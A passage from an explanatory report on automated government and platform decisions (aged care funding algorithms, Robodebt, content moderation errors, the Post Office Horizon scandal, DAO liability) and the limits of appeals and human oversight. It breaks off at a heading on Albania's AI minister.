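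Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override, and the Senate passed it on 2 July 2026 with only the governing Labor Party against. The bill would also entitle anyone assessed since the system began to a reassessment if they believe the algorithm got it wrong. Labor, which has a majority in the House of Representatives, moved to shut down debate on it there in August, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). No report of the bill's passage had appeared by early December.

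The government has offered narrower changes. Since 29 June, a delegate has been able to send an assessment back to the assessor if it contains a clear input error. The government also expects to have a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. Under the plan Rae announced in July, a delegate would refer a case to the head of the department, who could change the result. Rae expects this to help a "small number of people". Unlike the check for input errors, this route could change a result even when the answers were correct. But the assessor would still have to persuade someone who had not met the person being assessed.

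An independent review of both the funding and the urgency algorithms should report in the first half of 2027.

### When the law changed and the software did not

Software can prevent officials from using discretion that the law gives them. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalizes people on unemployment payments who miss appointments or fail to look for work, and in serious cases it can cancel their payments. In April 2022, Parliament changed the law to let officials decide whether to cancel a payment, but the computer system continued to cancel payments automatically.

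The Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that 964 people had lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final report Targeted Compliance Framework assurance review*. Some of these people might have lost their payments anyway, but nobody had considered their circumstances.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) accepted all the recommendations, according to its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*. It had also commissioned a legal review and an independent review of the software. The software review examined whether each rule in the system could be traced to a law or policy. A second Ombudsman report on the cancellations followed in December 2025.

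Restoring the override in aged care should be technically easier, because the tool already has an override button and asks assessors for a reason when they use it. But the algorithm follows detailed criteria in the Aged Care Rules, so the government would have to change those rules, the manual and the software together.

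## Why does automated moderation remove the wrong posts and accounts?

Automated moderation removes permitted posts mainly because almost all posts are permitted, so even a small error rate produces many wrongful removals. Other mistakes come from faulty databases, software that misses context, and people who try to get someone else's post taken down. A platform also writes its own rules, decides how many errors to accept, and usually counts them itself.

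### Matching known files and scoring new ones

Matching software compares each upload with a database of files that somebody has already identified, such as images of child abuse or recordings of a song. It reduces each file to a short "fingerprint" that survives small changes, such as a lower resolution, and looks for the same fingerprint in new uploads. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook said it had removed about 1.5 million copies of the video within 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Some copies got through because people had edited them, and Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions.

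Matching can show that two files are the same, but not why someone posted one or whether they had the right to. A news report that includes a clip of propaganda can match the propaganda. An error in the database also repeats with every match. YouTube describes a news channel that added public-domain footage of a NASA Mars rover to Content ID, YouTube's copyright-matching system. The channel ended up making claims against everyone else who used the footage, including NASA.

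Platforms use classifiers on posts that nobody has seen before and remove those that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose people publish a billion posts and 0.1 percent of them, or 1 million, break the rules. A classifier catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999 million posts. It removes 950,000 posts that break the rules and 9.99 million that don't, so fewer than 9 percent of the removals are correct.

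Raising the threshold reduces the wrongful removals but lets more violations through. The first row below is the example above, and the other two use invented error rates for higher thresholds:

| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Permitted posts removed | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | 950,000 | 50,000 | 9,990,000 | 8.7% |
| Medium (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.05%) | 800,000 | 200,000 | 499,500 | 61.6% |
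| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.005%) | 600,000 | 400,000 | 49,950 | 92.3% |

The 0.1 percent is realistic. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that adult nudity had a prevalence of 0.07 to 0.08 percent on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content 0.20 to 0.21 percent. Meta measures prevalence by what people view. The share of violations among all uploads may be higher because the software blocks some before anyone sees them.

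### How platforms keep the error rate down

Platforms usually reserve automatic removal for high scores and send less certain cases to human reviewers. They can't send every flagged post, because checking all 10.94 million in the first row at 30 seconds each would take about 91,000 hours.

Platforms also check posts that are more likely to break the rules, such as those users have reported. If 20 percent of a million reported posts break the rules, the same classifier removes 190,000 violations and 8,000 permitted posts, so 96 percent of its removals are correct. Reported posts are probably harder to judge than average, so the real figure would be lower. For borderline posts, a platform can add a warning screen or show the post to fewer people, which makes a mistake less harmful.

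Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision, the percentage of removals that were correct, at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, the figures were about 91 and 92 percent. In the example, a classifier that catches 95 percent of violations could reach 91 percent precision only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 10,600 permitted posts.

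These percentages still leave many mistakes. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports that Meta made more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Meta loosened its rules and its enforcement in January 2025 to reduce such mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that mistakes then fell by half while violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook. This looks like the trade-off in the table, but the threshold can't account for all of the change because Meta also changed its rules.

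### YouTube's switch to automation in 2020

YouTube moved deliberately in the opposite direction at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 it had fewer reviewers available and let software remove many videos without a person checking them first. For subjects such as child safety and violent extremism, it chose to accept more wrongful removals rather than miss dangerous videos. YouTube's published figures show what happened:

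| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Uploaders appealed against roughly 2.7 percent of YouTube's removals in the first quarter and 2.9 percent in the second. The share of successful appeals doubled over the same period, which the appeal rate alone would not have shown. YouTube limited the damage by generally not issuing strikes, the warnings that can cost a user their channel, when software alone had removed a video. It began returning more decisions to people that September.

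### A breast cancer post that the rules allowed

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to teach people the symptoms of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered nipples. Instagram's software removed the picture for nudity, although the rules expressly allowed nudity to raise awareness of breast cancer. The software had failed to recognize the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" in the picture.

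The case reached the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Once the Board selected the case, Meta restored the post, called the removal a mistake and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled against Meta anyway in January 2021. It asked for better detection of text in images and for notices telling users when software has made the decision.

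Instagram's written rules had a clear exception for the post, and a person who read the caption would probably have applied it, but the software enforced a cruder rule. With Australia's aged care algorithm, by contrast, assessors could see a problem but the rules didn't let them act on it.

### Why people lose whole accounts

A wrongful removal can also lead to someone losing their account. On Meta's platforms, a removed post may add a strike to the account. Strikes expire after a year, and Meta disables accounts with too many. It can also disable an account after a single severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material.

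Small error rates add up for people who post often. Meta says it wrongly removes less than one in 1,000 posts. If the rate were exactly one in 1,000 and mistakes were random, someone who published 1,000 permitted posts would have a 63 percent chance of losing at least one. Meta's reported rate is lower, but mistakes are not random, so someone who regularly posts about breast cancer may run into the same fault every time.

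In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and that Meta had often accused those the BBC interviewed of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. This accusation is probably so common in the complaints partly because a single false positive is enough to trigger a ban. Meta acknowledged in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem, according to Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?*.

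The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), drawing on reporting by the New York Times, describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who has run a Juneteenth organization for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. In a case like hers, the platform would punish the wrong person even if its classifier judged the post correctly.

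More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against account bans. Many banned users believe no person reviewed their appeals. Neither the promise nor the complaints show how many appeals a person reads.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) covers the first account ban that the Board examined. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and Meta overlooked both threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board upheld the ban but criticized the delay and the unclear rules on bans. It also received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who said Meta had banned them wrongly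 or without an explanation they could understand.

### What a reversal rate can show

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users contest a platform's decision with the platform and then with an independent dispute body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports the European Commission's count of 165 million decisions that users had contested with platforms. The platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million. The dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved.

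More detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers one such body from April 2025 to March 2026:

| Type of dispute | Platform overturned, where the centre reviewed the content |
|---|---|
| Platform removed the content | 52% |
| Platform left reported content up | 63% |
| Platform suspended the account | 35% |
| All disputes | 59% |

The centre also decided 7,378 cases in the user's favor by default because the platform had not sent the content. Including these cases would raise the overall figure from 59 to 88 percent, but default decisions don't show whether the platform was right. Account suspensions are the hardest to assess. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review the content in fewer than 150.

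Meta's precision of about 91 percent and a reversal rate of 52 percent can both be correct. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. If 20 percent of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and 2 percent of the others do, reviewers see 18 wrongful removals and about 18 correct ones. They overturn about half of the removals they review, although only 9 percent of all removals were wrong. They never see the other 72 wrongful removals.

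Campaign groups also affect the totals. Three organizations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes about content left up, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in 68 percent of them. Because these groups were looking for failures, their results show that failures exist but not how common they are. The centre does not separate decisions made by software from those made by staff. Its rulings are not binding, but in March 2026 Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude after the centre found that the image was blurred as the rules required.

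### Why 0.5 percent disputed does not mean 0.5 percent wrong

YouTube's Content ID has much lower dispute figures. Rights holders give it reference files, and when an upload matches one, they can claim the video and either block it or take its advertising income. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51 percent, and won 67 percent of those disputes, overturning about 0.34 percent of all claims.

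The true error rate could be much higher, because uploaders have good reasons not to dispute a false claim:

- In more than 90 percent of cases the rights holder takes the advertising income and leaves the video up. Someone whose video earns a few cents has little reason to object.
- The rights holder who made the claim is the first to review the dispute. If it refuses to give way, the uploader can appeal, but the rights holder can then file a legal demand to remove the video, which may bring a copyright strike.
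- Creators depend on YouTube for their audience. A paper by the digital rights group EFF, quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online*, describes them giving up income to avoid putting their accounts at risk.

YouTube data from the second half of 2023 fit this explanation. Of the uploaders who lost a dispute, 94 percent did not appeal, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. But a win doesn't prove that the claim was false, because an uploader also wins if the rights holder doesn't answer within 30 days.

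In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested YouTube's Content ID by uploading several thousand private videos whose copyright status they already knew. Content ID flagged 45 percent of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45 percent of those it should have flagged. The researchers attribute these errors more to the rules about who can use the system and to false claims by "copyright trolls" than to the matching technology.

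The share of all claims that are false may differ from 45 percent because, as with the classifier, it depends on the mix of uploads. If nine in ten music uploads contained something a rights holder could validly claim, about 8 percent of claims would be false at these rates. If only half did, 45 percent would be false. The test videos were not a random sample of uploads, so neither figure is a reliable estimate, but both are far above 0.35 percent.

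### False claims, mass reports and code words

Anyone can ask YouTube to remove a video through a public copyright form, and in 2025 its reviewers judged more than 6 percent of the requests to be likely false claims of ownership. Attempted abuse was more than ten times as common with this form as with YouTube's other removal tools. Some people pretend to be a celebrity or a large company. Others backdate their own work to make it seem older than a rival's, or use copyright to take down criticism.

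YouTube restricts Content ID to approved rights holders, 4,454 of whom used it in 2025. This reduces fraud but disadvantages small labels. Bechtold and his co-authors found that Content ID protected major labels' music more effectively than independent labels'. A fraudster who does get access can still affect thousands of videos with one false reference file.

A group that wants to silence someone can also file hundreds of complaints, which may move the account up the review queue or make it look dangerous. In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that used false reports against activists and government critics. A platform can reduce this risk by judging only the post and ignoring the number of complaints, but it then loses a useful warning when many people independently object to the same post.

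People who want to keep prohibited posts online avoid the words that filters flag. They write "unalive" for "kill", replace letters with numbers or use an emoji as a code for a drug. If the platform adds the new word to its filter, the filter catches innocent uses of the word as well, and the people evading it switch to another word.

Hate speech in less common languages can escape moderation even without code words. The Slovak group digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe hate speech that had mostly escaped the platforms' filters or that the platforms had never assessed. The centre ruled against the platform in 84 percent of the digiQ cases whose content it could review. Meta says its newer AI systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can keep up with changing slang and code words. That should help with both problems, since platforms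 have less need to ban individual words if their systems can interpret whole sentences.

### The platforms' case for automation

No workforce could check every post in advance. Google's *Transparency Center* reports that YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos for breaking its rules in the second half of 2025, and that figure excludes the videos it examined and left up. Moderation also has to be fast, because people can copy a livestreamed murder overnight, before a reviewer sees it the next morning.

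Moderation also harms the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that viewing violent and abusive material had damaged their mental health. When Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside contractors, it said that "repetitive reviews of graphic content" were better suited to technology, according to San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*. Matching is especially useful for this work because once one person has identified an abusive image, software can find copies without others having to look at each one.

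Software may now also be more accurate. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) says the newer tools are built on large language models. Meta says they make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10 percent more violations. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, Meta's AI found more than twice as much prohibited content as people did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Meta says its older tools were responsible for all five bans the New York Times asked about.

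These results are a good argument against going back to human review of everything. But Meta ran the tests, and its precision figures are for posts, not accounts. A system could do better on these tests and still wrongly ban many people if its remaining mistakes were in categories where one violation is enough for a ban. Outside reviewers could check for this by examining a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

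## Why did appeals and oversight not stop the harm sooner?

Appeals mostly corrected one person's result and left the faulty rule in place. The bodies that could have changed the rule lacked information or power, or trusted the computer. In Australia, a tribunal began explaining why Robodebt's averaging was unlawful more than two years before the government gave it up. In Britain, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, in cases involving faulty accounting software.

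### What recourse needs

A person harmed by a wrong decision needs several things to go right in order, and each of the systems described so far failed at one or more of them:

| Step | What it requires | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person learns of the decision while they can still act | Robodebt letters went to old addresses |
| Reasons | The person can tell what to challenge | Arkansas did not adequately explain its cuts to home care |
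| A reviewer with power | Someone can replace the result | No owner of a frozen Parity wallet had anyone to ask except the whole Ethereum network |
| A decision in time | The answer comes before the harm is done | The Dutch redress agency missed most of its court deadlines |
| Correction of the rule | Everyone else with the same problem benefits | Robodebt kept averaging after losing individual cases |

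Small weaknesses at each step add up. If each of the first four steps works for 80 percent of the people who reach it, only 41 percent get the right result in time. Correcting the rule is the only step that helps the other 59 percent and the people who never complained.

Amy Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the department behind Robodebt could have compelled employers and banks to produce the records it demanded from recipients. Some people who had left the benefits system never knew they had a debt, because they had no reason to check their government inbox.

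### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

Australians who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which made a fresh decision on the evidence. Appeals were free, and the tribunal's rulings were binding, unlike those of many reviewers. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five rulings explaining why Robodebt's averaging was unlawful.

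The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, neither appealed Carney's rulings nor stopped averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that this kept the problem quiet because his rulings were not public, while an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have been. The newspaper reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases that went against debts based on averaging and 114 that accepted averaging. A minister told parliament the first number was 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

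The department had a plausible excuse, since a ruling at this level settled only one person's case and some tribunal members had accepted averaging. But their disagreement was a good reason to seek a ruling from a higher body. The government had a financial incentive not to. Accepting a defeat cost it about A$4,100, the average unlawful debt, while losing an appeal would have put the whole A$1.76 billion in doubt.

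Staff also had no organized way to learn from the rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of welfare appeals told the Royal Commission she had not read the key 2017 decision. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee a year, so a few people assigned to look for repeated legal objections could probably have found the 2017 decision.

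The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined appeal practices at four agencies, including Centrelink's successor, Services Australia. None of the four had a public strategy for learning from tribunal decisions. They often sent documents to the tribunal but did not attend the hearing. The median appeal took 16 weeks for Services Australia and 127 weeks for the Department of Home Affairs.

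The old habit of disregarding the tribunal's views also persisted. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts affected by "income apportionment", another way of spreading earnings across benefit periods. That October the department announced it would follow its own reading of the law.

### Misleading the Ombudsman

The Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017 and could have raised the legal problem for everyone at once. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, held the 2014 legal advice against averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March 2026, reconstructs what happened when the Ombudsman asked for it:

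1. In February the Ombudsman requested any legal advice about averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, withheld the 2014 advice from the reply.
2. The Ombudsman then asked for that advice specifically.
3. On 1 March the department supplied it with an explanation that Wilson had approved. The explanation falsely implied that the advice concerned a different plan, and that Human Services had since changed the plan to meet the legal concerns.

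In April the Ombudsman published a report that treated the scheme as consistent with the law. The deception only partly explains this, because a draft appendix written after the misleading reply had described the averaging accurately and concluded that no statute authorized it. Somebody removed the appendix before publication, and the Commission could not say why.

The Ombudsman's published report then reassured the people running the scheme. Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, testified that she thought the legal question had been settled, partly because the report included a letter from the head of Social Services saying the scheme met legal requirements. The letter was the government's own assurance, reproduced in an independent body's report. In 2018 Musolino even suggested inviting the Ombudsman back to "validate the process".

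The Royal Commission had referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which reached these conclusions:

| Person and role | Main allegation | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, senior manager at Human Services | Helped mislead Cabinet in 2015 | Corrupt conduct: he told Social Services officials that the plan would not use averaging, while intending that it would |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct: she did so intentionally |
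| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Cleared: she suggested some of the false wording, but had not been involved in 2015 and had no motive to deceive |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer at Human Services | Held back or distorted legal advice | Cleared: she misstated the law, but believed what specialist lawyers had told her |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Misled Cabinet, blocked legal advice and stopped a consultants' report | Cleared: the evidence on the advice and the report pointed to her deputy, Malisa Golightly |
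| Scott Morrison, social services minister and later prime minister | Let Cabinet be misled | Cleared: he could rely on his department's assurance that no new law was needed |

Golightly died before the Royal Commission began, so she could not give her side. The four clearances also mean less than they may seem to, because the Commission was looking for dishonesty. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration". Morrison's budget submission, for example, contained 51 proposals, and the Commission accepted that no minister could re-examine the legal basis of each. That is believable, but it means the final check before approval was a signature from the department seeking it.

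Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings. The Commission decided on the balance of probabilities, and important admissions made to it cannot be used in a criminal court. It had at first declined to investigate, and changed course only after its own inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. Withnell and Wilson had both retired by the time the report appeared, nine years after the misleading reply.

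### The Post Office and the computer's word

In Britain the reviewers were criminal courts, which had ample power to intervene. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls, when a branch had less cash than its accounts showed. If Horizon reported a shortfall that did not exist, the subpostmaster still had to pay it. The Post Office could also bring its own prosecutions, and it accused hundreds of subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting.

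English law made these charges hard to defend against. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended dropping this requirement because it found it cumbersome and thought most computer errors were obvious or came from bad data entry. Parliament repealed the requirement, and courts returned to an older presumption that a machine works properly unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

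Presuming that a computer is working correctly is a sensible default for a breathalyser or a phone bill, where a defendant can often get an independent check. With Horizon, the evidence needed to rebut that presumption was in error logs held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Subpostmasters had trouble justifying a request for those records without first showing that something was wrong. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly sought more Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The court convicted her of theft and sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was pregnant.

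The Post Office also told many callers that nobody else was having problems, so people who could have compared their cases did not know about each other. The evidence was brought together only when 555 claimants sued. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Hundreds of others remained, and many of those convicted were too old, ill or distrustful to go back to court. So in May 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions as a group, by statute. The government accepted that this might clear some people who had stolen money. That risk seems reasonable, since the faulty evidence had made it impossible to tell many of the innocent from the guilty.

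A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could produce errors, while the organization maintained that its data were always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the affair. The legal presumption that computers work correctly remained in place after the convictions were overturned. The Ministry of Justice did not call for evidence on changing it until January 2025, five years after the High Court's ruling.

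### Who answers for a DAO?

Someone harmed by a DAO first has to find a person or organization to sue. The ledger may show every vote and payment, but Plöschberger and colleagues observe that a public record does not by itself identify anyone who is legally responsible. Some DAOs set up a company or foundation to sign contracts and appear in court. This helps only if that body can change what the software does.

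American courts have begun to treat DAOs without such a body as groups of people. Ooki DAO ran a trading platform whose founders had handed control to token holders, partly hoping to avoid regulators. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, sued the DAO itself and delivered the papers through a help chat box and an online forum. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment, imposed a penalty of about $644,000 and ordered the website shut down.

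Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains that the court accepted Ooki as an unincorporated association under California law. An earlier case about its predecessor, bZx DAO, had gone further by allowing that token holders might be partners in a general partnership, where each partner can be personally liable for all of the partnership's debts. But the Ooki ruling is a weak guide to contested cases because the judge heard only one side.

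Andrew Samuels lost money on tokens issued by Lido, a service that lets people earn rewards on their ether, and sued Lido DAO and four investment firms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025), a company appearing on Lido's behalf argued that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management". This argument used "code is law" as a defense, since software cannot pay damages. It is hard to reconcile with the allegation, listed in Dynamis LLP's *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, that more than 70 employees managed Lido's operations.

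On 18 November 2024 the judge allowed the claim that Lido was a general partnership to proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), three of the four firms stayed in the case because Samuels alleged that they had "meaningfully participated" in running Lido. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged this about it. People who carry on a business together for profit can form a partnership without meaning to.

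The Lido DAO ruling concerned large investors accused of helping to manage the business. It was preliminary, as the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* stresses, and Samuels still had to prove his allegations. The industry complains that the ruling reaches too far. In The Defiant's *California rules governance participants are liable for Lido DAO's actions*, a lawyer for the investment firm a16z Crypto warns that even a forum post could make someone liable, which overstates the ruling.

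A more serious problem is that if taking part creates liability and staying idle avoids it, cautious holders have another reason not to vote, and BonkDAO was cheap to raid because its holders were idle. Forming a company that limits members' liability would avoid this problem and still leave victims someone to sue, but it would not identify an anonymous attacker.

### Can a human reviewer fix this?

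After such failures, the usual proposal is to have a person make the final decision. The Royal Commission wanted automated systems designed "with human agency" at their centre, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green tested whether people can oversee algorithms effectively. He compared 41 policies that called for human oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice.

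Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they may override it when it is right. He also argued that a promise of oversight can make matters worse, because an agency can use it to defend adopting a system it could not otherwise justify. He would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to get the public's approval for that case.

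People who check an automated system's output can be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this by having 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

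However, people may not defer to computers any more than they defer to each other. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants saw the same kind of advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, and the researchers found no greater tendency to follow the algorithm. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, regardless of its source. The third experiment, conducted with civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find that pattern. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

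How much a reviewer helps also depends on what the reviewer knows. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. This supports letting an Australian care assessor who has spent hours in someone's home override the computer. It gives much less support for an override by an official who sees only the figures the computer used.

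The choice of cases matters as well. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all wrong decisions and mistakenly changes 3 percent of correct ones:

| Cases reviewed | Wrong before review | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary decisions | 50 | 25 | about 29 | about 54 |
| 1,000 appeals | 500 | 250 | 15 | 265 |

The same reviewer makes ordinary decisions slightly worse but nearly halves the errors among appealed decisions. Requiring a person to approve every decision is therefore a poor substitute for an appeals process that people can use.

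A weak reviewer can still be useful to an institution as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest an automated system can likewise absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and they had to handle a situation they had little practice in.

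The subpostmasters fit her description closely. They could not inspect Horizon or correct its faults, but they paid for its errors, and some went to prison. Australia's aged care delegates are in a similar position, since they answer for results they cannot change. Withnell and Wilson are different, because each knew something important and could have told the people who needed to know.

### What European law guarantees

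The European Union makes some of these steps legal rights. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

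The word "solely" could let an organization avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes, but the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score that led a lender to refuse her a loan, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Robodebt-style arrangements in which one body calculates the result and another approves it would therefore be harder to defend in Europe.

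In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. Under that standard, Robodebt's notices would have had to disclose the averaging.

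These rights mainly help a person contest their own result. The EU's AI Act adds duties for the organizations that build and use the systems. It classes as high-risk the AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and it requires oversight by people who understand the system's limits and can override it. It also gives affected people a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. These duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

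The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not cover systems like Robodebt. However, an authority that replaced the same rules with a trained model would have to comply with the Act.

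## What administrative power do AI agents hold today?

In publicly documented cases, AI agents rarely make the final decision about anyone's money or rights. Most find information or prepare documents for a person. A few decide and act without a person approving each case, usually where little is at stake or where people can still block the result. An agent's title is a poor guide to its power. Albania's AI "minister" had not started evaluating public contracts more than a year after its announcement, while agents with no title cast votes backed by 7 million tokens in a DAO.

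### A scale of authority

An agent's authority depends on what has to happen before its output affects someone:

| Level | What the agent does | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Finds or summarizes information | Tells an official that a payslip is missing |
| Drafts | Prepares a document that a person finishes | Writes a letter for the official to edit |
| Decides subject to sign-off | Proposes a result that takes effect when a person approves it | Recommends refusing a claim |
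| Decides and executes | Acts without approval of the individual case | Refuses the claim and sends the letter |

Human sign-off is a check on an algorithm only if the person can refuse to give it. Australia's aged care delegates formally make the funding decision but cannot change the funding level the algorithm sets, so in practice the algorithm both makes the decision and carries it out.

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, uses three similar grades: assistive, semi-automatic and automatic. It treats an agent's permissions, such as a spending limit or an expiry date, separately. The distinction is useful because a fully automatic agent may have very little power.

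AI agents can pay each other, for example. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), since updated with data to 1 September 2026, reports 432,913 payments through one system that lets software pay for online services by itself. The median payment was about a tenth of a cent, and the total was $130,171. About 80 percent of that total moved on a single day, and much of that day's volume was the same money passing from account to account.

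### Albania's AI minister

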